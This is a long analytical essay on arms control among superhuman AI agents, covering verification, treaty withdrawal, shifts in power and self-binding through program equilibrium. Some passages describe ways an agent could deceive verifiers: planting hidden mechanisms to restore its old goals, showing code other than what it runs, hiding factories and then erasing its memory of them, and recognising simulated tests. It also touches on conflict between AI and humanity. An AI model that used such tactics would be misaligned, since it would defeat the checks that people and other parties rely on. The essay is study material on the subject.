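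One remedy is to show the evidence to a trusted body instead of publishing it. Carnegie and Carson argue that properly equipped international organisations can analyse and act on sensitive intelligence while protecting it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers such sharing critical to effective verification, despite the risks to both the intelligence agencies and the organisations. Agents could use a sealed box like the one DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest, in which copies of several agents examine A's evidence and report only a verdict. B would still learn that A had detected the cheating, which might be enough for B to work out how.

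Egel and Vaynman point out that information collected through a treaty's own monitoring is easier to share, because sharing it doesn't reveal a secret source. Agents with better sensors of their own therefore still have a reason to want shared cameras and inspections, which may give them evidence they can show to others even when they learn nothing new.

Publicizing violations can also weaken an agreement. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations makes cheating look more common and more threatening, so enforcers who understand this expose violations selectively. An agent that would comply if it believed one agent in twenty was cheating might start to arm if it learned that six in twenty were.

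### How much doubt is acceptable?

Real monitoring always leaves some doubt, so each party has to decide how much it will accept. In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Gallagher traces this problem through the nuclear test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the dominant US assumptions about verification shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable agreement on significant limits. Supporters had to build coalitions slowly, within and among states whose interests and ideas conflicted. The end of the Cold War did not settle how much verification, or what kind, was appropriate.

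More data would not necessarily have settled it either. Suppose two factions in a government agree that a treaty would bring a benefit of 20 and that there is a 5% chance of a serious breach going unnoticed. One faction puts the harm from such a breach at 100, so it expects to lose 5 and supports the treaty. The other puts the harm at 600, so it expects to lose 30 and opposes the treaty. If better sensors cut the chance to 1%, the second faction would expect to lose only 6, and both should support the treaty. But a faction that opposes the treaty for other reasons can always think of another way the other side might cheat.

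Some of this comes from human institutions. In 1988 the Defense Department wanted to declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a "material breach", which could have given the United States grounds to end the ABM Treaty. The State Department opposed this, and the White House never made the declaration. A single agent with consistent goals would have no rival departments or legislature to persuade. An agent made up of many copies with different jobs might develop something like departments, but it could probably settle their disputes faster. A single agent should also be less prone to sincerely doubting evidence because it dislikes where the evidence leads.

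An agent might still pretend to have doubts. One that would accept a 5% risk could insist on 1% to get more access or better terms, which is the incentive to misrepresent that Fearon describes. Third parties can also feign doubt to avoid acting. Roberts suspects that some governments disputed American evidence of violations because arguing was more convenient than joining in the punishment. Evidence that anyone could check would remove this excuse, but third parties would still be reluctant to act.

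Honest agents could also reasonably accept different levels of risk. One that could survive a surprise attack might accept a 5% chance of a hidden breach, while a more vulnerable one might not accept even a 1% chance.

An agent that tolerates some risk may also tolerate small breaches that it has detected, and its rival can take advantage of this. Suppose again that the victim loses 15 by punishing, and that punishment undoes all the harm so far. If the victim loses 3 from each small breach, a rival can commit four of them, for a total of 12, before the victim has reason to respond, even if perfect monitoring reveals every breach as it happens. The Reagan administration similarly warned that small violations could become precedents for more threatening ones.

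### When several agents could punish

The problem gets worse when several parties could punish the cheat. Suppose each of five agents loses 8 units from a breach, and punishing it would undo the harm but use 15 units in total. Together they would recover 40 units by giving up 15, or 3 each. But an agent punishing alone would give up 15 units to recover 8, and each would do best if the other four did the punishing. So all five may let the breach pass even if they understand this.

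Unequal stakes make this harder for states. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in making North Korea comply, while East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's compliance. Britain and France disagreed for much of the 1920s about how strictly to enforce the limits on Germany, and the German government exploited the disagreement. When the UN Security Council voted in 1999 to create a new inspection body for Iraq, China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. According to Koch and colleagues, Iraq had reportedly used bribes and economic incentives to win support from countries with influence in the Council, most notably Russia and France.

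Of the four cases Koch and colleagues studied, only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended peacefully in compliance, and it was also the only purely bilateral one. Four cases are too few to prove much, especially since all were chosen because somebody had cheated. But the reasoning applies to any group of agents that weigh their own losses. If one of the five stood to lose 20 from the breach, it would take on the 15 by itself, and the other four would benefit without contributing. A clever cheat would therefore try to keep each victim's loss below 15, or compensate the one most likely to act.

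## What would keep an agent from withdrawing?

A party that no longer wants an arms agreement doesn't have to cheat, because most agreements let it leave. The 1972 ABM Treaty on missile defences allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary circumstances jeopardised its "supreme interests", according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause with three months' notice, and the departing state must tell the UN Security Council which events it believes jeopardised those interests.

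The departing government decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at stake, so that condition rules out very few withdrawals. Governments want a withdrawal clause because they can't foresee everything that might happen while a treaty lasts. The notice period is more useful in practice, since it gives the other governments time to protest, offer something, or arm.

### Four departures

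North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that the withdrawal needed only one more day to take effect. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The treaty's other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the unresolved question has had no visible effect on North Korea's nuclear weapons program.

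The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty and left on 13 June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. It left to develop and deploy a missile defence system (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). President George W. Bush had rejected any treaty "that prohibits us from pursuing promising technology to defend ourselves" (*The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, 2002). Russia called the decision a mistake but said it did not feel threatened. The treaty's joint commission could not impose sanctions even for violations, and a lawful exit was not a violation.

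In August 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty, again after six months' notice. Its main stated reason was Russia's 9M729 missile. American officials also pointed to China, which was not a party to the treaty and had built many missiles with the banned ranges.

Russia, by contrast, suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, although the treaty had no provision for suspension, and said it would stay within the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because it allowed only one extension, which Russia and the United States had already used (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, podcast, 2026).

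Since then, no treaty has limited American or Russian long-range nuclear forces. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for another year. President Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). But DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that Moscow says Washington never answered. Lewis and Stein discussed press reports of a handshake deal to respect the limits for six months, but American officials denied that there was one. DeCamp writes that by late September there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers.

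That restraint is a poor substitute for a treaty. Lewis argues that without verification or agreed definitions, each government can decide for itself what counts as a deployed weapon. He would not be surprised if American submarines went back to sea carrying more warheads, and he thinks the Russians would not know.

Talks on a successor to New START have not begun. Averre's *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026) reports that Trump promised "a better agreement" days before the treaty expired, and that he wants China in it. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there were no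 grounds for saying that formal talks would start, either with the United States alone or with China too, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

The three countries also disagree about who should join the negotiations. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Russia says Britain and France should join if China does.

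Iran could be the next country to leave a treaty. Its members of parliament debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The chairman of parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass the necessary law once Iran's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

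### What warning is worth

When an agent withdraws openly, an inspector has nothing to uncover. An agent that tracked a rival's construction and purchases might see the preparations a year before the rival gave notice, which would help if the agent could use that year to catch up. But the early warning would not give it any more power to make the rival stay.

Agents could at least choose notice periods more carefully than states have. Suppose B could double its forces within 40 days of leaving, and A would need 90 days to match it. A 50-day notice period would close the gap, provided that B didn't start building until the period ended. A would have to monitor that, so a notice period is more useful when monitoring is good. It offers little protection when the departing party doesn't care about the rule, as North Korea's single day of notice shows.

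### Why parties stop wanting a treaty

An agent might withdraw because a new technology changes what the limits are worth to it. Suppose a ban on missile defences saves each of two agents 10 units a year by sparing them a race, and each gives up only 2 because the defences barely work. If agent A then finds a design that works, it may be giving up 15 units a year under the ban, and it will leave, even though neither agent misjudged anything when it signed. A cap on training computation can similarly lose its value as training methods improve.

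*The Purposes of Arms Control* observes that supporters of the same agreement may expect its benefits at different times, and that its purpose can change while it is in force. A party that has already received most of its benefits has less reason to stay than one still waiting for them.

The other main reason to withdraw is a shift in relative power, which is harder to deal with because parties that see it coming will act before it happens. This is a case of the commitment problem that Fearon described. The political scientist Robert Powell showed that such shifts can lead to war even if both sides have perfect information. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this work to a possible conflict between people and AI systems.

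The argument starts from a declining party that is strong today and a rising party that will be stronger tomorrow. The declining party would keep the peace if the rising party promised not to use its future strength to demand more. But once the rising party is strong, it will gain by demanding more, and nothing will stop it. Both know this today, so the declining party can't rely on the promise. It may therefore do best to fight while it still has the advantage. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 to prevent Russia from growing stronger.

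### A war between two well-informed agents

Suppose agents A and B have 100 units to divide in each of ten periods. They can share the units or fight over them. The winner of a fight gets everything from then on, but the fight destroys 20 units in every remaining period, and each agent bears half of that loss. A wins with probability 0.7 if they fight in the first period, but only 0.4 if they fight later. Both agents know all of this.

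If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units a period, or 600 in total. Under peace, A can get at most 100 units in the first period and 50 in each later period, because from the second period on B could get 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units a period by fighting and won't accept less. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 9 × 50 = 550 units to A, so A fights, even though peace would have preserved 200 units.

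| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight now | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| They keep the peace, on the best terms A can get | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |
| They keep the peace, and B takes only 40 units a period from the second period on | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

Both agents would prefer the last row to war. B would gladly promise it, since it would get 360 units instead of 200. But in the second period, B could raise its share from 40 to 50 by threatening to fight. A knows that B would do this, so B's future strength prevents the deal.

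A can get 600 units by fighting today and B can get 450 by fighting tomorrow, so a deal would have to give them 1,050 units in total, but there are only 1,000. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement has the same form, in that a deal fails when the parties' best alternatives to it add up to more than the whole stake.

Better foresight makes this worse. If A had not foreseen the shift, it would have expected to keep its 0.7 chance and might have accepted, say, 70 units in the first period. In the second, it would have discovered its weakness and settled for perhaps 40 a period. A would have ended with only 430 units, but there would have been no war. Superhuman agents would be less likely to avoid war this way, because they would be more likely to foresee the shift.

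The result depends on the numbers. A gains by fighting only if the agents have more than five periods to divide, so agents that expect to be around for a long time have more reason to fight over a lasting shift. Larger losses from fighting could make peace the better choice for A. If each agent lost 13 units a period instead of 10, war would be worth 570 to A and peace up to 577. Nobody knows how destructive a conflict between superhuman agents would be, so it's hard to say whether they would gain by fighting.

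### Would sufficiently rational agents find a bargain anyway?

Some people who write about AI think that sufficiently rational agents would avoid war with each other. War wastes resources, so two such agents should work out who would win and at what cost, and divide the resources to match. On this view, agents that predictably end up with less than they could have had shouldn't be called rational.

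In the example, A and B already agree on the odds and the damage, but B will reopen any division that matches today's odds. Fighting is A's best choice given what B will do later, and demanding 50 units will be B's best choice given its strength. Together they waste 200 units, and neither can prevent that by reasoning better on its own.

A lottery for the whole stake, with the same odds as the war, would be worth 700 units to A and 300 to B, more than either expects from fighting. But as Clifton noted, something has to bind the loser to the result. If A won the lottery, B could wait one period and then fight for an expected 450 units. If A won a war instead, B couldn't fight again.

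Defenders of the view usually reply that a sufficiently rational agent could bind itself. If B could bind itself to take only 40 units a period, there would be no war. This reply saves the claim only by changing it, because peace would then depend on B's ability to bind itself and not on its reasoning. It isn't obvious that great intelligence would give an agent that ability, let alone the ability to convince a suspicious rival that it had bound itself.

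A bolder suggestion is for the agents to merge into a single agent that pursues some mixture of their goals, which would leave no separate B to make new demands. But before A merged, it would want to know that B had put in everything it owned and had not kept back a copy of itself with a few factories. Arms control has the same problem of checking that a declaration is complete, but much more would be at stake in a merger.

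The example shows that seeing a better outcome isn't enough to reach it, though the optimistic view is right that one exists and that clever agents would see it.

### Changing what each side stands to gain

Agents that can't bind themselves might still be able to change the payoffs so that staying is better than withdrawing. States have tried several ways of doing this, and the example shows roughly how much each would have to achieve.

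In staged reductions, the parties disarm in steps so that power never shifts much at once. Suppose A's chance of winning falls to 0.6 in the second period, 0.5 in the third and 0.4 in the fourth, instead of dropping all the way in the second. A can now take the whole 100 units in each of the first three periods and 50 in each of the other seven. A's total of 650 is more than the 600 it can get by fighting at the start, and B would never do better by fighting than by waiting. Goldstein reports a more general finding from Fearon (1996) that rational parties may be able to keep reaching bargains throughout a continuous shift in power.

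When the treaty itself causes the shift, for example because one agent has more to dismantle than the other, the agents can choose the pace. START I spread its cuts over seven years. Inspectors must verify each step before the next one begins, and superhuman inspectors would do this faster, allowing more and smaller steps in the same time.

Staging helps much less with shifts that start outside the treaty, because nobody can schedule a discovery. Goldstein worries that AI's abilities may jump suddenly as developers train it with more data and computation, or as it learns to improve itself. Sudden shifts between states have been dangerous. His examples, taken from the political scientist Jack Levy, include Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked Russia.

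Compensation means paying the declining party in advance. If B had 60 units saved from before the first period, it could give them to A at once. A would then get 610 units from peace, and B would keep 390, which is more than the 200 it could expect from war. This payment needs hardly any verification because A can count what it receives, though if B paid in technology, A would want to test it first. A promise to pay later would not work, because B would have as much reason to break it as any other promise. If B had no savings, it could borrow from a third agent, but only if that agent was confident it could collect the debt once B had grown stronger.

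Compensation can require large concessions from states too. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that China had responded to a request to stop building nuclear weapons by asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own. He called deep cuts "a hard thing".

A hostage is something valuable that a party loses if it breaks its word. B could gain 10 extra units each period by breaking its promise to take only 40, so with nine periods left, the hostage has to be worth more than 90 units to B to make the promise believable. That amount falls by 10 each period, so whoever holds the hostage can return it gradually. The hostage should be worth little to A, or A will be tempted to keep it, and it should be held where B can't take it back by force.

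The agents would have to verify that the hostage was what it seemed. A rare machine might serve as a hostage, but a copy of B's own software probably would not, because B could have made a thousand others, even if it said that it valued every copy. Whoever held the hostage would also have to judge whether B had broken the agreement, which would be easy if B openly demanded 50 units and harder if it cheated in secret.

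The ABM Treaty left most of each country open to attack by the other's missiles, which was something like an exchange of hostages. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains such limits by the idea that neither side will start a war if neither can hope to win one. But either side could lawfully withdraw on six months' notice, so the treaty gave each about six months of security. The United States withdrew to build missile defences, which began to reduce its exposure to attack.

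B could also give up some of its future strength by destroying whatever would have produced it. If this raised A's later chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.46, peace would be worth up to 100 + 9 × 56 = 604 units to A, just enough to prevent the war. B would have to forgo only about a fifth of its expected gain in power. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise in a dispute over whether AI systems may improve themselves, because even a limited right to improve brings a limited shift in power. That seems too pessimistic, since the declining party can often accept a limited shift. Goldstein also recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities, which is a compromise of this kind.

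Dismantling requires more verification than the other remedies do. A would have to confirm that B had destroyed the right things, had no substitutes hidden elsewhere, and couldn't quickly rebuild what it had destroyed. A could easily misjudge how quickly B could rebuild. To meet New START's limits, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines, and inspectors could confirm that the tubes were out of use. Lewis found it hard to learn how the Navy had disabled them, but his impression is that the work was fairly reversible and that nobody had poured concrete into the tubes.

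B would also have to finish dismantling its factories before it gained the upper hand. If dismantling took three periods and gaining the upper hand took only one, A would again be relying on a promise. And if B's growing strength came from its knowledge or its ability to improve its own software, B would have to change itself rather than dismantle factories, and A would have to be sure that B had done so.

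## Could agents bind themselves where states cannot?

A government can sign a promise, but it can't stop a later government from breaking it. An AI agent runs on software, so it might be able to rewrite itself to keep a promise and then show its rivals the result. If that works, many incentive problems in arms control would end once agents learned to bind themselves. Game theorists have studied the ideal case, in which each party can read the other completely, and found that binding commitments could achieve a great deal.

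### Programs that read each other

Suppose two agents each decide once, at the same moment, whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets 2. If both arm, each gets 0. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each agent gets 1 more by arming, whatever its rival does, so both arm and get 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

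Suppose each agent hands its decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither agent would gain by replacing its own. In one equilibrium, both agents submit a program that doesn't arm if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise arms. Each agent then gets 2. An agent that submitted anything else would face an armed rival and get 0 at best, so neither has a reason to switch, even though they meet only once and can't punish each other afterwards.

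This arrangement is fragile, because an extra space in one program's code would make both sides arm. Two agents that had independently written equally peaceful programs would also fail to cooperate.

### Proof instead of an exact copy

Later researchers replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches every proof up to a certain length for one that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and arms if it doesn't. No other program can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

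Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. This result is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, and the other's cooperation depends on its own search for such a proof.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Take any statement P. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem says that it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that two copies of DupocBot cooperate. If P had a proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The proof system can follow that reasoning, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and both copies find the proof and cooperate. (The version for searches of limited length also has to keep track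 of how long the proofs are.)

Small changes in design can reverse the outcome. One variant cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will arm. Two copies of it both arm, because a proof that they will arm causes them to do so, even though the variant sounds more trusting than DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that when the variant meets DupocBot, the variant cooperates and DupocBot arms.

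Clifton takes a more general result from a 2010 paper by Kalai and co-authors. Agents that know everything relevant about each other can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone, provided they can make their commitments depend on each other's and base their choices on a shared random draw. That would include the bargain that a rising and a declining agent failed to reach because the rising one couldn't bind itself. Agents could also credibly threaten to punish cheating when doing so would leave them worse off than ignoring it. Much the same holds for agents that have secrets, if they can disclose them conditionally.

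But the agents may not choose the good outcome. Duclaux and colleagues prove that mutual arming is still an equilibrium, because an agent facing a program that always arms can do no better than to arm too.

### Rewriting goals and building a successor

A short program can settle one decision, but an arms agreement has to govern many decisions over years, including some nobody foresaw. Several proposals would therefore bind an agent's goals rather than its individual decisions.

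*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an agent can sometimes serve its present goals by changing them, if others can observe the change and treat it better for it. In the shifting-power example, B would gain 10 units a period by breaking its promise to take only 40. If B rewrote its goals so that it counted breaking the promise as a loss of 15 units, it would keep its word. It would then get 360 units instead of the 200 it could expect from war, leaving it better off even by its old goals.

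B might also plant a hidden mechanism that would restore its old goals once it was strong. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that spends a lot of computing power searching itself because it can't rule out having planted such a mechanism and then erased the memory. They also point out that an agent's reputation is less reassuring if it can change its goals, since it may have built its honest record under goals it no longer has.

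Two agents could also merge their goals. Suppose each scores outcomes with a formula, called a utility function, and one formula counts telescopes while the other counts forests. Both agents could switch to a single formula that gives telescopes a weight of 0.6 and forests 0.4, and then neither would gain by cheating the other. Leskelä notes in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* that merging goals this way suits agents whose goals fit into compact formulas, unlike those of present AI systems.

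Clifton describes a variant in which the agents build a successor whose goal is to act according to their treaty. They could watch each other build it and then hand over their weapons. Because it would have one purpose, they might be able to make it much simpler than themselves and easier to check.

Leskelä also considers a more modest joint project: an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the agents, which would only judge whether their commitments were sincere. If several agents built it together, no single agent could easily bias it. But it would have to keep growing as they did, and might eventually use more resources than their cooperation saved.

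### Agents that obey their states' treaties

States might gain some of this ability through the AI agents that work for them. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, such an agent would find the relevant provisions, consider plausible readings, and estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty. If the risk exceeded an agreed level, the agent would refuse.

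An AI agent loyal only to its government would be less likely than a human official to refuse an unlawful order or leak it to the press, so a state that replaced its staff with such agents would be harder to trust. Agents that follow treaties could restore this restraint on the state, and perhaps strengthen it enough that states would need fewer intrusive inspections.

Agents may be close to having the legal skill this requires. In the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock international court for law students, judges gave anonymously submitted AI-written briefs average to superior scores but found their substantive analysis weak. It is harder for one state to know that another's agents have the treaty in their instructions and that it will stay there. A government could also pass forbidden work to agents in a department that the agreement doesn't cover. The legal reasons an agent gives may not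 be the ones that determined its decision, and frontier models have become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

### Is the displayed code the code that runs?

Program equilibrium depends on each agent running the program it has shown. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. If both players can do this, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game without programs, leaving aside deliberate randomising.

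In the arms example, one such player is enough to prevent cooperation. If B can arm while displaying a peaceful program, it will. A expects this, and would get −1 by cooperating but at least 0 by arming. So both arm, just as they would if neither had shown any code.

B could try to prove that its display was genuine by letting A read the memory of its machines directly, or by running on computers that A had helped build or that a trusted third party owned. Like the warhead tests, these arrangements depend on equipment that neither side has tampered with. Even if they worked, they would show only that one machine was running the displayed code. B might have a second system elsewhere, with its old goals and a hidden factory to direct, in which case its declaration would again be correct but incomplete. Completeness is harder to verify for software than for missiles because software is easy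 to copy, though a copy still needs chips and power to run, and weapons to do much damage.

The agents could avoid part of this problem by putting the constraint on their weapons instead of on themselves. Suppose that every missile obeyed only launch orders approved by a treaty program that both agents had built. A would no longer need to know what B wanted or how many copies of B existed, only that no missile could receive orders another way and that B had no missiles outside the system. Both conditions are difficult to check, but checking them is an ordinary arms-control task. This approach would help much less if the danger came from a discovery or a piece of software.

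Agents might also cooperate without being certain about each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated prisoner's dilemmas among eight simple programs, each of which received only partial evidence about which program it faced. They varied transparency from 0, where the evidence revealed nothing, to 1, where it identified the opponent exactly. They also varied caution, meaning how probable it had to be that the opponent deserved cooperation. With caution at 0.8 and evidence about the opponent's behaviour, full cooperation was impossible at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached it at 0.48. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, and with caution at 1, full cooperation required complete transparency.

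These thresholds do not indicate how much real agents would need to see. They depend on an assumption about an unsolved question in logic, and without that assumption there is no single threshold. More importantly, the eight programs were fixed in advance, whereas a rival agent would try to write a new one designed to pass for a trustworthy one.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose A does have B's true code. It still has to work out what the code will do. Rice's theorem, proved in the 1950s, says that no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has some property, such as never ordering an attack. (The only exceptions are trivial properties that every program has or that none has.)

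Suppose A had a perfect checker and B knew how it worked. B could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The program would attack if the checker returned "never attacks" and do nothing if it returned "attacks", so the checker would be wrong either way. Greater intelligence doesn't help A, because the theorem covers every possible checker.

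Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so A could in principle examine them all. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

However, the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A could use a checker that sometimes returns "can't tell" and treat that result as a refusal. DupocBot does roughly this when it arms because it has found no proof. If B wants A's trust, it has good reason to write a program that is easy to check and to supply the proof itself, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Such a program might run for a fixed number of steps, be unable to change itself, and contain only one instruction that could order a launch, guarded by a simple condition.

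Glass (2026) says in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that formally verifying an adversary's program is hopeless in practice. That is probably right if the adversary can submit any program, but too pessimistic if it must submit one designed to be verified.

But a superhuman agent is unlikely to fit into a program that simple. Agent B could put a simple program in charge of its missiles, with the rule "launch only if attacked", but agent A could verify that rule completely and still not know how B would decide that an attack had taken place.

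### Opaque and unequal minds

Leskelä doubts that advanced agents would be readable even to one another. Developers have made AI systems more capable mostly by training them in larger and more complex environments rather than by working out the principles of thought, so the resulting systems may be as messy as brains. People at least share an evolutionary history that adapted them to understand each other. Agents trained in different ways by different developers would lack such a shared history, and might be worse than people at showing that they were honest.

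Superior intelligence may not be enough to overcome this. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet researchers still can't explain most of its behaviour from a map of how those neurons connect. One reader of the essay objected that the comparison is imperfect, and it is, because the map leaves out the strengths of the connections, whereas an AI agent could hand over every number in its network. Having those numbers would make it easier to run a copy of the agent, but not necessarily to understand it.

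Unequal abilities make this harder, because a stronger agent might hide an intention where a weaker one couldn't find it. Leskelä also points out that an agent could secretly change something in the world before it made itself readable. For example, B could build an automatic weapons factory, set it to start in five years, and erase its memory of doing so. Even if A then read B's mind perfectly, it would find only peaceful intentions, so it would still have to inspect the territory.

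A could run a copy of B in simulated crises instead of trying to interpret B's code. But as Duclaux and colleagues note, testing deters bad behaviour only if the system can't tell the tests from real situations. B would be very good at spotting simulations, so A would have to build one realistic enough to fool it.

Agents may gradually overcome some of these difficulties. Leskelä suggests that they might redesign themselves to be more readable because readable agents could make more deals. If so, the first superhuman agents would be poor at binding themselves, but their successors would be much better at it. Clifton warns that an agent in a close race might not be able to spare the time to redesign itself.

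### What language models do with each other's programs

Until recently, practical evidence on programs that read each other was discouraging. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Language models are much better at reading programs, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a practical form of program equilibrium in which they act as approximate interpreters of each other's policies.

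Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best performer, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and revealing class names replaced, and 84.2% of the time with all the names in the code scrambled. Newer models would presumably do better, but the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to deceive a reader.

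The accuracy an agent needs in its predictions depends on the stakes. Suppose that when a model predicts cooperation, it is right 88% of the time. With the payoffs in the arms example, an agent that cooperated after such a prediction could expect 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 1 = 1.64, compared with the 0 it gets when both arm. If the payoff for being caught unarmed were −100 instead of −1, the agent could expect to lose about 10, and its predictions would have to be right more than 98% of the time for cooperating to beat that 0.

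Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other for ten rounds, revising them between rounds after reading the opponent's previous program. They told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents, but honesty didn't reliably win when the researchers simulated evolution among the three types. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the non-deceptive and the deceptive type could form a stable population. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

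Glass replaced code with ordinary English. In each round, one player either split a sum of 60 equally or took it all. A language model read both players' written strategies and decided which the player would do. Each of nine strategies played all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. The winner was "Mirror", which shares only with strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always shared and the one that always took came last. Two other models judged the same pairs and agreed with 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

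When Mirror meets itself, however, sharing and taking are equally consistent with its rule, and the judge happened to choose sharing. DupocBot's result doesn't depend on such a choice, because Löb's theorem implies that it shares with a copy of itself.

Models also seem able to draft agreements. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, they proposed contracts to one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did.

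These results suggest that reading and drafting will not be the main obstacles, at least when the text isn't written to deceive. But the experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner and by Glass guaranteed that agents used the strategies they displayed. Rival agents would have to verify this themselves.

### Commitments that clash

Perfect credibility would not prevent the miscoordination that Clifton describes, in which both parties in Fearon's $100 example commit to demanding $60 and end up fighting. To see how often this might happen, suppose each agent can insist on $60 or stay flexible and accept any share of at least $40. They split the money evenly if both are flexible, and each gets the $30 that war is worth if both insist.

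| | B is flexible | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A is flexible | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A insists | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A does better by insisting if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be flexible. If the agents have no way to tell which of them should yield, then in one equilibrium each insists half the time, so they fight a quarter of the time.

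If B knows that A will read B's commitment and adapt to it, B can bind itself to demanding $60 and leave A with $40. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself before reading the other's commitment. Clifton suggests that agents could add fallback commitments, for example to try another round of bargaining if their first demands are incompatible. This should help, though their second demands could clash too.

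Safe Pareto improvements are another kind of fallback. The agents agree in advance to change what happens after a clash, so that each is at least as well off however the bargaining goes. For example, they could replace the war with a lottery that gives each an even chance of the $100 and costs each $5 instead of $20, which would make a clash worth $45 to each.

The agents also have to bargain as though a clash were still worth only $30. Otherwise both would always insist, because they would have less to fear from a clash, and each would get $45, the same as it could expect before. If they bargain the old way, they still clash a quarter of the time, but each can now expect $48.75.

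This only partly solves the problem, because the agents clash as often as before, though each clash wastes less. They also have to adopt the arrangement before either makes a demand that rules it out. And each has to verify that the other, or the delegate it sends, bargains as if war were still the alternative. Leskelä notes that the commitment to such delegates' modified incentives must already be credible.

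Better commitment could also encourage threats. Clifton warns that a modest improvement in credibility might lead agents to commit to threats more often, which would increase the losses from conflict. Leskelä is more hopeful, because an agent that wants a deal will help verify a promise, while the target of a threat has little reason to help verify the threat. Simple automatic weapons are an exception, since the target can understand them without help.

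### How sure would an agent have to be?

If agents could bind themselves and prove it, A in the shifting-power example would have to judge whether B had really changed itself. B's earlier incentive to break its promise would no longer matter. A gets 640 units from peace if B has changed, and at most 550 if B is pretending. Fighting now gives A an expected 600, so A should keep the peace if it is at least 56% sure that B's change is genuine.

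Verifiable commitment would thus turn a problem of incentives into a problem of verifying minds. How confident A must be depends on how much it would lose if B deceived it. If a false promise let B take everything after the first period, A would be left with only 100 units, so it would have to be about 93% sure that it had read B's mind correctly.
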